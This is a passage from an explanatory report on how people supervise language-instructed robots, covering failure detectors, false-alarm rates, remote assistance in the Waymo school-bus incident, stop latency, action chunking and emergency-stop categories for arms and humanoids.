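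Training works better when it describes the errors people make with automation than when it orders them to be careful. Parasuraman and Manzey's review concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, but one kind of training reduced it in an experiment Skitka reports. An automated aid gave six wrong directions to 144 students working alone or in pairs. With ordinary training, they followed an average of 3.84 of the six. Those told during training that they must verify every direction followed 3.31, which was not a reliable improvement. Those taught how people come to follow wrong directions and miss events the aid doesn't announce followed 2.59.

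The better training cut these errors by a third, but students still followed more than two out of six wrong directions, and it did not help them notice events that the aid had missed. Adding the word "Verify" to each direction had no measurable effect, and neither did having a second person watch. A company that assigns two people to the same screen may therefore get no more oversight than it would from one.

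Supervisors could also form their own judgment before seeing the robot's. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists examine X-rays with advice from an AI system. Those who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the advice were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. This independence helps only when people's own judgment is good. An owner who knows what the starter looks like should decide first, but a new remote worker who does the same may reject correct advice about the milk.

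The tray of doubtful items works this way if the robot hides its answer until the supervisor has chosen. But it helps only with decisions the robot stops to ask about. If the arm grips the wrong bowl while the supervisor is looking elsewhere, something has to draw their attention back.

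## Alarms and questions from the robot

A robot that detects its own problems can alert the supervisor, who then doesn't have to watch it constantly. But the alert helps only if the supervisor responds with the right answer and the robot acts on it sensibly. Most engineering research focuses on detecting the problem.

### Fixed rules

The simplest detector is a hand-written rule. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, used two such rules for a walking robot that explores unfamiliar ground. The robot alerts its supervisor if it moves less than 4 centimeters for more than 12 seconds, or if it covers no new ground for 10 seconds.

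Anyone who reads these rules can predict when the alarm will sound. Similar rules in the kitchen would catch an arm that freezes over the sink or keeps failing to grip a wet plate. They would not catch the arm throwing away the starter, because it makes steady progress toward the bin.

### Detectors that learn what trouble looks like

Learned detectors look for less obvious signs. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, built one called FIPER. It learns only from successful runs, so nobody has to make the robot fail on purpose. FIPER calculates two scores each time the robot plans a new action chunk.

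The first score measures how unfamiliar the scene is. FIPER feeds the robot model's compressed version of the camera image to two small neural networks. One has fixed random weights, and the other was trained to copy the first one's output on images from successful runs. The copying error is larger when the scene doesn't resemble those runs, so FIPER uses that error as the score.

The second score measures how scattered the robot's possible movements are. These models start from random numbers, so the same image can produce different movements. FIPER generates a batch of action chunks and calculates their entropy. The entropy is fairly low if half the samples pass the kettle on the left and half on the right, because the samples within each group are close together, but it is high if the samples go in all directions.

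FIPER adds up each of its two scores over a short recent period, so that one odd image doesn't set off the alarm. The alarm sounds only when both totals exceed thresholds based on 50 successful runs for each simulated task and 10 for each real one. Römer and colleagues tested this on three simulated and two real tasks, and also tried an alarm that sounds when either total is too high.

| Alarm sounds when | How they set the threshold | Failures caught | Successful runs with a false alarm |
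|---|---|---|---|
| Both totals are high | Separately for each moment | 91% | 35% |
| Both totals are high | For the run as a whole | 72% | 16% |
| Either total is high | Separately for each moment | 100% | 95% |
| Either total is high | For the run as a whole | 98% | 82% |

The first setting sounded the alarm after 30 percent of the allowed time on average, which is early enough to be useful. But it also interrupted about a third of the runs that would have succeeded. Few successful runs exceed the threshold at any one moment, but each run has many moments in which it could. The team also chose the settings that worked best on these same five tasks, so results on a new task would probably be worse. The robot models were smaller than today's VLAs, and each could do only one task.

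Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *SAFE*, built a failure detector for VLAs that do many tasks. A small network takes the numbers in the VLA's last layer, just before they become a movement, and converts them into a failure score. It learns from successful and failed runs, and adds less than a millisecond to each step.

SAFE, a failure detector, was tested on a real arm with 13 tasks, three of which were kept out of training. Given one failed and one successful run picked at random, it scored the failed run higher about 87 percent of the time on tasks it had trained on, but only 64 percent of the time on new ones. Guessing would give 50 percent. In simulation, the average for new tasks was 78 percent. The 64 percent figure from the real arm matters most for a household robot, because its owner can always think of a new order.

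*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer detector that needs neither failed runs nor a batch of samples. It looks for unusual last-layer features and for disagreement between successive action chunks. A robot usually carries out only the first part of a chunk before planning again, so the unused part overlaps with the next plan. If the two keep disagreeing, the robot is probably in trouble. On six real tasks, the two signals worked well in different cases, and combining them was more dependable than using either alone. Results still varied widely. On a measure that combines catching failures with avoiding false alarms, where 1 is perfect, the detector scored 1.00 for one VLA on a kitchen task and 0.63 for another on a task with cups.

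These detectors can warn that the bowl is about to slip, but they are unlikely to detect that it is the wrong bowl. If the planner instructs the VLA to put that bowl in the bin, the VLA succeeds by doing so. The scene may be familiar, the sampled movements may agree, and the last-layer features may look normal.

### A second model that watches the scene

Noticing the wrong bowl requires comparing the scene with the owner's order. *MotorMind* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses a general-purpose model that can interpret images and text to do this. The system splits an instruction into subgoals and carries out each one in short movements, such as 12 millimeters forward. Meanwhile, its Monitor keeps checking new camera images for problems such as a dropped object or a wrong target.

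The Monitor can raise a STOP alert, which cancels the movements still waiting to run. The robot finishes its current movement first, so this is not an emergency stop. But if the arm has gripped the wrong bowl, the alert can keep the robot from putting it in the bin. In one real run, the arm was heading for a white bowl instead of the blue cube it should have been picking up. The Monitor flagged the mismatch, and the robot went on to finish the task.

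Li and colleagues also tested how well models judge such scenes, with 80 questions about whether a movement had brought the robot closer to its subgoal and 80 about whether the subgoal was complete.

| Model | Correct about progress | Correct about completion | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 55% | 65% | 0.3 seconds |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76% | 83% | 8.7 seconds |

The fast model is only slightly better than chance at judging progress. The slow one is more accurate, but if a problem begins just after it receives an image, it can't detect the problem until the next check, so the alert could come more than 17 seconds after the problem begins. That might still be soon enough to save the starter, which takes about half a minute to reach the bin, but not a mug sliding off the counter.

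All the reasoning parts of MotorMind use the same model. If that model mistakes the starter for old porridge when planning, it will probably make the same mistake when monitoring. A second model is a better check if it comes from a different developer and receives the owner's original words, not only the planner's subgoal. Li and colleagues tested MotorMind without the planner, the replanning and the final check, but not without the Monitor, so the Monitor's contribution is unclear.

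### Asking for the right kind of help

An alarm that only signals a problem leaves the supervisor to work out what the robot needs. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) separated three cases: the robot has a suitable movement available, it does not know what the person wants, or it knows but cannot do it.

Their system, UPS, generates ten possible movements and uses a learned simulator to predict where each would lead. A language model describes the outcomes in words. UPS then narrows them down by conformal prediction, as KnowNo does, with "none of these" as one of the options. What remains determines the robot's response:

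- One movement: the robot carries it out.
- More than one answer: the robot asks what the person meant.
- Only "none of these": the robot asks someone to steer it, and learns from the correction.

If the owner says "put the bowl away" and the predicted movements end in either the fridge or the cupboard, a short question settles which place the owner meant. If the owner has already said "fridge" and all ten predicted movements knock the bowl over, another question would be useless because the robot needs physical help. KnowNo would not detect this second problem because it assumes that the robot can carry out any action it selects.

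Yuan and colleagues compared UPS with two other ways of getting corrections. In one, a person watched and stepped in whenever they saw fit. In the other, the robot called for help when several versions of its model disagreed. The table shows the average share of each run that needed human input, counting a question as one time step.

| Task | Person decides | Models disagree | UPS |
|---|---|---|---|
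| Put a cup in one of two bins | 10% | 16% | 6% |
| Insert a block in one of two holes | 6% | 26% | 5% |
| Put a nut on a peg (simulated) | 20% | 27% | 6% |

In the block task, UPS did barely better than the person watching, but these percentages don't measure the effort of watching. Someone who decides when to step in has to follow every run, while a UPS user can wait for a request. That advantage depends on the simulator. If it wrongly predicts that a bowl will land upright, the robot may go ahead without asking.

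### Whether alerts help people supervise

Detector studies usually don't include a supervisor, but Jiang and colleagues had 20 people, mostly novices, supervise a four-legged Spot robot as it explored outdoors. When the robot got stuck, they could mark a point on the map for it to walk to. They also had to check labels on objects the robot had detected, so they could not watch it constantly. Each person did three ten-minute sessions in random order: one with no alerts, one with alerts from the fixed rules, and one with alerts from a learned model.

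The model learned from 134 simulated missions. In training, it estimated how much progress the robot would make alone and how much a person's help would add. It tended to send an alert when the robot's estimated progress alone was low and the estimated gain from help was high.

| Average per session | No alerts | Fixed rules | Learned alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (square meters) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
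| Number of alerts | None | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by help and progress | None | 47% | 63% |
| Workload, as people rated it (0–100) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

People explored 19 percent more ground with learned alerts than with no alerts, and 14 percent more than with fixed rules, even though the fixed rules produced more alerts. Their workload was also lower with learned alerts. Trust in the robot did not differ significantly between the three conditions. Participants said alerts were most useful when they were focused on the labeling task.

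This is good evidence that well-timed alerts can help a busy supervisor, at least when the robot's main problem is getting stuck. A stuck robot loses time, and the supervisor can usually see what is wrong. Throwing away the starter is a different kind of failure. Using the same training goal for safety alarms would also be unwise, because the model may not alert a person when it predicts that their help will achieve little. A new remote worker who has handled several calls badly should still be alerted when the bowl is over the bin.

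### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms when failures are rare. Suppose a robot does 1,000 tasks and fails at 20 of them. A detector that catches 90 percent of the failures and sounds a false alarm in 10 percent of the successful tasks would produce 18 correct alarms and 98 false ones.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed tasks | 18 | 2 | 20 |
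| Successful tasks | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 116 | 884 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 116 alarms are real, or about 16 percent. With FIPER's rates of 91 and 35 percent, about 5 percent would be real. In general, if p is the share of tasks that fail, d the share of failures the detector catches, and f the share of successful tasks with a false alarm, the share of alarms that are real is:

pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

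As the robot improves, a smaller share of the alarms are real. If the robot fails only 0.2 percent of the time, fewer than 2 percent of the same detector's alarms are real. For half the alarms to be real at the original failure rate, false alarms would have to fall from 10 percent of successful tasks to 1.8 percent.

Few detectors are that precise on new data. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) tested several on two VLAs in simulation. They set the threshold of one, modeled on SAFE, to give false alarms in 5 percent of successful runs, but it gave them in 26.5 percent of the successful runs held back for testing.

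They also calculated whether it is worthwhile to respond to an alarm by stopping and starting again. Even with a detector that recognized every failure immediately, restarting was worthwhile only if false alarms occurred in no more than 2.0 to 3.3 percent of successful runs. Above that rate, unnecessary restarts wasted more than the early stops saved. This limit depends on the weights they chose. They counted a restart as equivalent to ten ordinary runs, and every failure was simply a run that ran out of time, so ignoring one did little harm.

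Checking an alarm in the kitchen can take much less time than a restart. If the supervisor takes 20 seconds to look at each of the 116 alarms, they spend about 39 minutes to catch 18 failures, or just over two minutes per failure. That is worth it to save a starter, but not to save someone from moving a plate. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues likewise found that a milder response reduced the harm from false alarms. When the arm paused, backed away and resumed by itself, the extra harm from acting on alarms was 3 to 13 times lower than with a restart, though acting on them was still not clearly better than ignoring them.

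A true alarm can also come too late. In 32 of 66 failures by one VLA, the robot had less than an even chance of finishing from every saved point in the run, whether it continued or backed away first. An alarm in those runs could save time, but neither response was likely to rescue the attempt.

### How people respond to false alarms and misses

The 20-second calculation assumes that the supervisor keeps looking. Joachim Meyer, who studies warning systems, distinguishes compliance, which means responding when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which means treating silence as a sign that nothing is wrong. False alarms mainly reduce compliance, so the supervisor responds slowly or not at all. Misses mainly reduce reliance, so a supervisor who has lost a starter without any warning begins checking the counter again.

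Stephen Dixon and Christopher Wickens found roughly this pattern when people operated simulated drones with imperfect alarms. In a later experiment with Jason McCarley, false alarms reduced reliance as well as compliance. A manufacturer therefore can't assume that an oversensitive detector is the safe choice. If the supervisor ignores half of the 116 alarms at random, they catch 9 failures instead of 18, and the share of failures caught falls from 90 percent to 45 percent.

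Graded alarms are a possible remedy. Suppose the robot gives an urgent alarm when its failure score is very high and a quieter caution when it is moderately high. The same 116 alarms might divide like this:

| Grade | Real | False | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 12 | 10 | 55% |
| Caution | 6 | 88 | 6% |

A supervisor who answers every urgent alarm and ignores every caution catches 12 failures, up from the 9 they caught by answering half of the ungraded alarms. But a supervisor who used to answer three quarters of the ungraded alarms would have caught 13 or 14, so this person would catch slightly fewer with grading. With these invented numbers, grading helps only if people would otherwise ignore more than a third of the alarms, or if they still respond to some of the cautions.

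The robot can also respond to a caution without interrupting anyone, for example by slowing down, taking another photograph, or putting the doubtful item on the tray for later. The alarm's grade should depend on the possible harm as well as the failure score. A moderately high score should trigger an urgent alarm when the bowl is over the bin, but perhaps only a caution when the arm is holding a plate over the counter.

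### When the supervisor gives the wrong answer

Supervisors can respond promptly to an alert and still give poor help. Jiang and colleagues also tested their learned alerts in simulation, with artificial supervisors that were based on data from 27 people and always responded immediately. In the ten seconds after an alert, the robot explored an average of 15 square meters with expert-like help and 12 with novice-like help. The same model produced the alerts, so much of the difference probably came from the quality of the help.

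A driving case shows how a wrong answer can undo a correct stop. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that on January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, approached a school bus that was picking up children on the other side of the road. The bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out, and the Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for it. Three other cars then drove past the bus.

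A Waymo sent a question to a remote worker in Novi, Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth car had passed, the worker replied "No." The Waymo drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed, but nobody crashed. This account is preliminary, and the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

The question covered two things, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active. A "No" could mean that either part was false, so the recorded answer does not show what the worker got wrong. The question also did not mention that the car would drive on after a "No." A clearer version would be "I have stopped for a school bus. Are its red lights flashing or its stop arms out?", with "I can't tell" as a third answer.

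The NTSB has not said what the worker could see. The bus's cameras recorded the scene, but the worker may have had a small, delayed or partly blocked picture. The passing cars may also have made the bus look as though it had finished loading. These are guesses, and the remedy depends on what the worker saw. If the stop arm was clearly visible and the worker missed it, the worker may need training or more time. If the worker could not see it, the worker needs a better view. Investigators can find this out only if the company stores the exact images the worker received.

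The car also relied too heavily on the answer. It had already stopped, so a wrong "Yes" would only have meant a short wait, while a wrong "No" put children at risk. It would be safer to accept "Yes" at once but require more evidence before acting on "No," such as another check of the stop arms or a second person's answer. There is no public information on whether the car's software still detected the signals when it drove off.

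The January incident was part of a longer-running problem. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), the US road safety regulator is examining whether a software update fixed the cars' behavior around school buses. Most of the incidents came after November 2025, when Waymo said it had updated every affected car. Waymo says it has received no school bus citation since March 2026, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026). It is not clear how many of the incidents involved a remote worker.

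The kitchen robot could repeat the Austin mistake if it held up the bowl and asked, "Is this fresh food?" A remote worker who sees gray paste would reasonably say no, and the robot would empty the bowl into the bin. The robot should show a picture of the whole counter and ask, "May I throw this away? I can't undo it." If the worker answers "Keep it" or "I can't tell," the robot should leave the bowl where it is. If the worker says to throw it away but the owner's instructions mention a starter, the robot should ask the owner before emptying the bowl.

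## Stopping or correcting the robot in time

Even a supervisor who makes the right decision may act too late. Suppose the kitchen robot is carrying a plate across the counter when the owner reaches for the kettle. A remote supervisor sees the arm heading for the owner's hand and presses stop, but the arm keeps moving until the stop takes effect. Intervention latency is the time from the start of the problem to the moment a human action changes what the robot does.

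### How far the arm moves before it stops

The distance depends on the arm's speed v, the total delay T before it starts to brake, and its deceleration a:

d = vT + v²/(2a)

The first term is the distance the arm covers at full speed during the delay, and the second is the braking distance. The delays below are invented to show the method. The arm moves at 0.5 meters per second and brakes at 2 meters per second squared.

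| What has to happen | Time | Distance the arm moves |
|---|---|---|
| The video reaches the supervisor | 0.3 s | 15 cm |
| The supervisor notices the problem | 0.7 s | 35 cm |
| The supervisor decides to stop the arm | 0.5 s | 25 cm |
| The supervisor presses the button | 0.4 s | 20 cm |
| The command reaches the robot | 0.2 s | 10 cm |
| The robot finishes its action chunk | 0.5 s | 25 cm |
| The arm brakes | 0.25 s | 6 cm |

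The delay before braking is 2.6 seconds, so the stopping distance is 0.5 × 2.6 + 0.5²/(2 × 2) = 1.36 meters. Many robot arms cannot reach that far, so this one would hit the hand or finish its movement before the brakes stopped it. Brakes twice as strong would shorten the distance by only 3 centimeters, because nearly all of it comes from the delay.

If the stop command makes the motor controller drop the rest of the chunk, the delay falls to 2.1 seconds and the distance to 1.11 meters. The robot travels 25 centimeters less, with no extra effort from the supervisor.

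A spoken correction takes much longer. To say "go around her hand," the supervisor needs the same 1.5 seconds to see the problem and decide, then 1.2 seconds to speak. Speech recognition takes 0.7 seconds, transmission 0.2, the planner 1.5, and the wait for a new action chunk 0.5. The total is 5.6 seconds, during which the arm could travel 2.8 meters before changing course.

Speech is still useful for mistakes that develop slowly. An owner who sees the robot take the sourdough starter off the counter has about half a minute to redirect it by voice, but it is too late once the starter is over the bin.

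### Delayed pictures and slow networks

People who steer an arm directly cope with delay surprisingly well. Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, found that most operators used a "move-and-wait" strategy without being told to. They were so consistent that he could use their performance without a delay to predict accurately how long a task would take with one.

Ferrell had used a very simple arm. Black (1970), in *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*, repeated the test with an arm that could move and turn in every direction. He delayed the picture by 3.5 seconds by running one videotape through two recorders, the first recording and the second playing back. Three people stacked blocks, moved a peg between holes and placed a plate over a peg. All three would move the arm, then wait for the picture to catch up. Each wait added slightly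 more than 3.5 seconds, and the most precise movements needed the most waits. Holding still was also hard, because even breathing could shift the control.

Move-and-wait is safe because the arm stays still between commands. A language-instructed robot keeps moving while its supervisor waits for the picture, so the supervisor cannot use this strategy unless the robot itself pauses. A manufacturer could have the robot hold the bowl over the bin for three seconds before tipping it. With the delays in the example, a supervisor who was watching could stop the robot in that time.

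Robotaxi companies have recently disclosed the one-way network delays between a car and the remote worker who advises it. The figures below are from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026).

| Company | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, workers in the US | 150 ms | Not listed |
| Waymo, workers overseas | 250 ms | Not listed |
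| Nuro | 200 ms | Not listed |
| Motional | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to the car | Not listed |
| Zoox | Not listed | 333 ms |

Aurora and Tesla gave neither figure. The other companies reported their own numbers and may not all have counted the same steps. The report cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, but notes that nobody has established a limit for remote assistance, where the worker gives advice and the car drives itself.

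If a robot arm moves at 0.5 meters per second, a delay of 250 milliseconds in each direction adds 25 centimeters to its stopping distance, and a delay of 500 milliseconds each way adds 50 centimeters. Safety calculations should use the worst-case delay, because the delay when someone needs to stop the robot may be much longer than average.

A network can also fail completely. Several of the companies said their cars typically pull over if they cannot reach a remote worker in time. Similarly, the supervisor's computer could send a household robot a short signal several times a second, and the robot could stop if it no longer received them. Without this safeguard, the robot could keep moving after a lost connection had cut off both the supervisor's view and the stop button.

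### Deciding to step in

The 1.2 seconds for noticing and deciding is based on an obvious danger and a supervisor who is already looking at the arm. When a robot is only performing poorly, people have to judge whether it will recover without help, which can take much longer.

Some of the researchers who tested alerts with the Spot robot also studied this judgment. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) had 27 people watch a simulated robot explore four tunnel systems. Eleven participants were novices, eleven had some experience with AI or robotics, and five were experts. In each system, the robot eventually got stuck or made a poor choice, and participants could place one point on the map for it to drive to.

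Everyone saw the same recorded behavior until they intervened. The simulation then stopped, and the researchers later calculated how much ground the robot would have covered after that point.

Novices stepped in significantly earlier than experts or people with some experience. They reacted to plain signs such as the robot stopping near a wall, whereas experts gave it more time to recover by itself. The extra patience seems to have helped. The robot covered more ground with help from experts or people with some experience than it did alone, but help from novices made no significant improvement. In one scenario the robot did better alone than with human help, because its real mistake came late and only a few people recognized it.

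Novices also rated their confidence highly, at 7.0 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.8 for experts and 4.2 for the middle group, although only 19 people answered that question. A company therefore cannot identify its weaker supervisors by asking who feels unsure.

Five experts are too few to say much about experts in general. People could intervene only once, so they couldn't correct a poor first attempt. Having to choose when to intervene may also have changed their timing. The statistical analysis treats each person's four decisions as if they came from four different people, which makes the differences look more certain than they are.

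In this experiment, waiting also had no consequence except lost time. When a robot arm is moving toward someone's hand, it is better to step in early, as the novices did. A pause button works in both cases, because a novice who presses it too early can still take as long as they like to make the correction.

### How action chunks slow the robot's response

A VLA needs time to compute each action chunk. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) reports that π0 spent 46 milliseconds on a high-end consumer graphics card just preparing to generate a chunk, although the arm needed a new movement every 20 milliseconds. A speed-optimized version of OpenVLA still took 321 milliseconds. Faster hardware helps, and a π0.5 model took about 67 milliseconds in a 2026 experiment. But *FutureRTC* (2026) notes that the delay grows as VLAs get larger or run on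 distant computers.

Black and colleagues developed real-time chunking to keep the arm moving during this computation. If a chunk takes 100 milliseconds to compute, the arm will carry out five more 20-millisecond movements before the new chunk is ready. The method "freezes" those five and generates later movements that follow smoothly from them. With this method, a robot lit a match despite delays of more than 300 milliseconds.

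Smooth movement can mislead a supervisor about how responsive the robot is. With a 300-millisecond delay, 15 movements are already fixed when the VLA receives a new instruction.

The wait also depends on when the instruction arrives. *FASTER* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calculates the reaction time of a VLA that computes its next chunk while moving. If L is the time to compute a chunk and E is the time the robot spends on each chunk before starting the next, the reaction time ranges from L to L + E and averages L + E/2.

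With L = 0.1 seconds and E = 0.5 seconds, the robot reacts after 0.1 to 0.6 seconds, or 0.35 seconds on average. If it stood still during each computation, the average would be 0.40 seconds. Computing in the background therefore makes this robot react only slightly sooner, though it moves much more smoothly. Lu and colleagues shorten L by generating the first movements of each chunk in one step instead of ten, so the arm can begin to respond while the model generates the rest.

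Long chunks can also make a robot start moving when it should be waiting. In *Learning to Assist*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a π0.5 model to help people assemble things, for example by handing them a screwdriver when they put out a hand. In the training data, some chunks began while the robot was waiting and ended after it had started to reach out. From these chunks, the model learned to sometimes start moving while it was waiting, so it occasionally offered the tool before the person was ready.

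To test this, the team had the robot hold a tool for five minutes beside a person who sat still. When it carried out 12 steps of each chunk, or about 0.8 seconds of movement, it started an average of seven handovers that nobody had asked for, called false commitments. The researchers then added a steering method that samples 16 possible chunks, favors those that keep the arm near its waiting position, and pulls the arm back if it drifts. False commitments fell to zero. This comparison rests on very few trials, but false commitments were also more common with longer chunks in a larger set of tests.

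A robot that carries out only four steps at a time avoids most false commitments without steering, so the team compared it with a 12-step robot that used steering. In a test with 16 people who assembled a radio, the 12-step robot finished sooner and had fewer failures that required a reset, and 11 people preferred it. However, it bumped into people's hands eight times, compared with once for the four-step robot. Xu and colleagues attribute the collisions to its slower reactions. A manufacturer that chooses a chunk length for speed and smoothness therefore also affects how often the robot will touch someone, and the supervisor can do little about that risk.

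### Buttons, physical override and speech

A supervisor can interrupt a robot in several ways, which differ in speed and in how much they can express.

| Method | What it can express | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stop button | Stop | It must be within reach, and a remote one depends on the network |
| Pushing or holding the arm | Stop, or move this way | The person has to put a hand on a moving machine |
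| Speech | Almost anything | It is slow, and the robot may mishear or misinterpret it |

A button is quick because it has only one meaning, so the robot doesn't have to interpret it. Pushing the arm can be nearly as quick if the robot has sensors that detect the contact and software that makes the arm yield. Pushing suits a light, slow arm that is about to put a plate in the wrong place, but it is a bad way to stop a heavy humanoid, and a remote supervisor cannot do it.

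Speech leaves the hands free, but recognition software usually waits for a short silence before treating a sentence as finished. A small detector that listens only for the word "stop" can respond sooner. It will still miss some shouts, especially over a running tap, and it may react to a television or to someone saying "don't stop." If the supervisor needs 1.5 seconds to notice the miss and shout again, the arm moves another 75 centimeters. Manufacturers should measure these errors with shouts in noisy kitchens, because tests with calm voices in a quiet room would understate them.

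A system that recognizes every word of a correction must still interpret it correctly. *No, to the Right* (Cui, Karamcheti and colleagues, 2023) describes LILAC, an early system for verbal corrections. The user moved a robot arm with a two-axis joystick, and the user's words changed how the joystick moved the arm. After the instruction "pick up the book and insert it into the bookshelf," pushing the joystick moved the arm through that task. If the book was crooked, the user could say "tilt down a little bit," and the joystick would then tilt it.

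A study with twelve people compared LILAC with a version that didn't take corrections and with a robot that followed the instruction by itself. LILAC had the highest success rate at every stage of the tasks, and its advantage was statistically significant for grasping, moving the object and finishing the task. Participants also rated it significantly better on six of seven questions.

Some LILAC users relied on corrections so much that they steered the arm along one axis at a time. "Rotate" and "tilt" were ambiguous because people sometimes meant their own left and right and sometimes the robot's. LILAC could not interpret "undo that" because it processed each correction separately from what the user had said before.

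LILAC's arm moved only when the user pushed the joystick, so it stayed still if the user stopped to think of the right words. The experiment shows that corrections help people finish difficult tasks, but it didn't test whether people can give corrections fast enough to a robot that keeps moving.

A more recent surgical robot corrects itself as it works. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SRT-H*, trained it to clip and cut the tubes attached to a gallbladder. Its planner sends a second model either the next step or a correction such as "move the left gripper closer to me." In tests on eight pig gallbladders outside the animals' bodies, the robot completed every procedure without human intervention. In one video, the clip applier reaches for both tubes, and the planner corrects it to clip only one.

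The developers want to let surgeons give such corrections aloud, which is fairly simple because the second model already accepts them as text. But the planner produced the corrections in the eight successful runs, so those runs do not show how well the robot responds to a surgeon.

According to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary by DeepLearning.AI, the planner updates its instructions every three seconds. If a spoken correction had to wait for the next update, it could arrive after the clip had closed. The planner chose the right correction from 18 kinds of movement only 70 percent of the time, so a surgeon would sometimes need to overrule it.

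### Keeping the stop command out of the language model

A stop command should not depend on the planner, mainly because the planner is too slow. *SurgeCount* (2026) describes a two-armed robot that counts surgical sponges and uses a vision-language model to choose each skill. Over 481 calls, the model took an average of 8.85 seconds to respond, with a median of 7.31 seconds. If a stop command had to wait for an average response, an arm moving at 0.5 meters per second would travel 4.4 meters before it began to brake.

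The response time also varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 5.31 seconds. Designers can't allow for a stop that might take two seconds or 15, as they could if it always took 0.2 seconds.

The model might also misinterpret the command. It could take "stop" to mean "stop carrying the plate" and put the plate down on the owner's hand. Even if the planner interpreted the command correctly, the VLA might keep following its old instruction, as VLAs often did in the switching tests.

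A safer design sends the stop signal directly to a simple safety controller, which brakes the motors and rejects further movement commands from the planner or the VLA. A detector for the word "stop" can trigger the same controller, while the rest of the sentence goes to the planner. If someone says "stop, that's my starter," the arm halts before the planner works out what to do with the bowl.

The controller must also delete the rest of the action chunk. Otherwise, the arm could complete the interrupted movement as soon as the supervisor released the button. Machine safety standards already require that resetting an emergency stop not restart the machine by itself. A robot with a planner should also check the counter again before restarting, since the owner may have moved the bowl.

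### When cutting the power is dangerous

The international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, IEC 60204-1, defines three categories of stop:

| Category | What the machine does | Example with an arm carrying a bowl |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cuts power to the motors immediately | The brakes clamp and the contents may spill |
| 1 | Slows to a stop under control, then cuts the power | The arm slows smoothly, then the brakes hold it |
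| 2 | Slows to a stop under control and keeps the power on | The motors hold the arm in place, ready to continue |

An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, so it always ends with the motors losing power. Category 2 suits an ordinary pause, when the supervisor only wants time to think.

These rules work well for an arm bolted to a table, because its brakes can hold it in place without power. But a humanoid stays upright by constantly adjusting its joints, so it falls if it loses power while standing. A robot 1.7 meters tall can hit anything within about that distance. If it toppled like a rigid pole, its head would reach the floor at about 7 meters per second, or 14 times the speed of the arm in the example. A real humanoid would probably crumple and land more slowly, but it could still fall on an owner who pressed the button to protect their hand.

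A category 1 stop gives the humanoid time to crouch or sit before the power goes off. That may take a few seconds, during which the motors can still do harm, and the stop won't work if the fault is in the balance software. A category 2 stop keeps the humanoid standing, but it may have to take a step to stay balanced, so the owner cannot assume it will keep still.

The standards do not fully resolve this conflict. ISO 10218-1, the industrial robot standard revised in 2025, requires an emergency stop of category 0 or 1. ISO 13850, the general emergency stop standard, also requires that stopping not create new hazards, but a category 0 stop would create one on a standing humanoid. The 2014 edition of ISO 13482, which covers personal care robots, lists instability as a hazard that designers must reduce. In 2025, an ISO working group was still drafting ISO 25785-1, a separate standard for industrial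 robots that need active control to keep their balance.

Until a standard settles the question, a household humanoid could have two clearly different controls. One would freeze the arms but let the legs keep balancing, as the owner with a hand near the kettle needs. The other would lower the robot to the floor and cut the power. The manual should state how long each takes and how much clear space the robot needs around it.

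### Where a person cannot be the safeguard

The stopping formula can also give the highest speed at which the arm can stop within a distance d:

v = a(√(T² + 2d/a) − T)

The table uses the same braking as before. The person in the room, whose thumb is already on the button, needs 1.3 seconds in total. The remote supervisor, whose stop bypasses the action chunk, needs 2.1 seconds, and the automatic sensor needs 0.1 seconds. These delays are also illustrative.

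| Distance to the obstacle | Person in the room | Remote supervisor | Automatic sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 0.08 m/s | 0.05 m/s | 0.46 m/s |
| 30 cm | 0.22 m/s | 0.14 m/s | 0.91 m/s |
| 1 m | 0.68 m/s | 0.45 m/s | 1.81 m/s |

When the robot moves at 0.5 meters per second, the person in the room cannot prevent a collision with anything closer than 71 centimeters, and the remote supervisor cannot prevent one within 1.11 meters. Industrial robot standards limit an arm to 0.25 meters per second when someone guides it manually at reduced speed. Even at that speed, the person in the room needs 34 centimeters to prevent a collision, and the remote supervisor needs 54. Hands and robot arms in a shared kitchen will often be closer together than that.

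The supervisor has to act even earlier if the obstacle is moving toward the robot. Machine safety calculations commonly assume that people walk at 1.6 meters per second. At that speed, a person walking toward the robot would cover 3.8 meters while the remote supervisor reacted and the arm braked, and the arm would move 1.1 meters toward the person in the same time. The supervisor would have to act when the two were 4.9 meters apart, which is longer than many kitchens.

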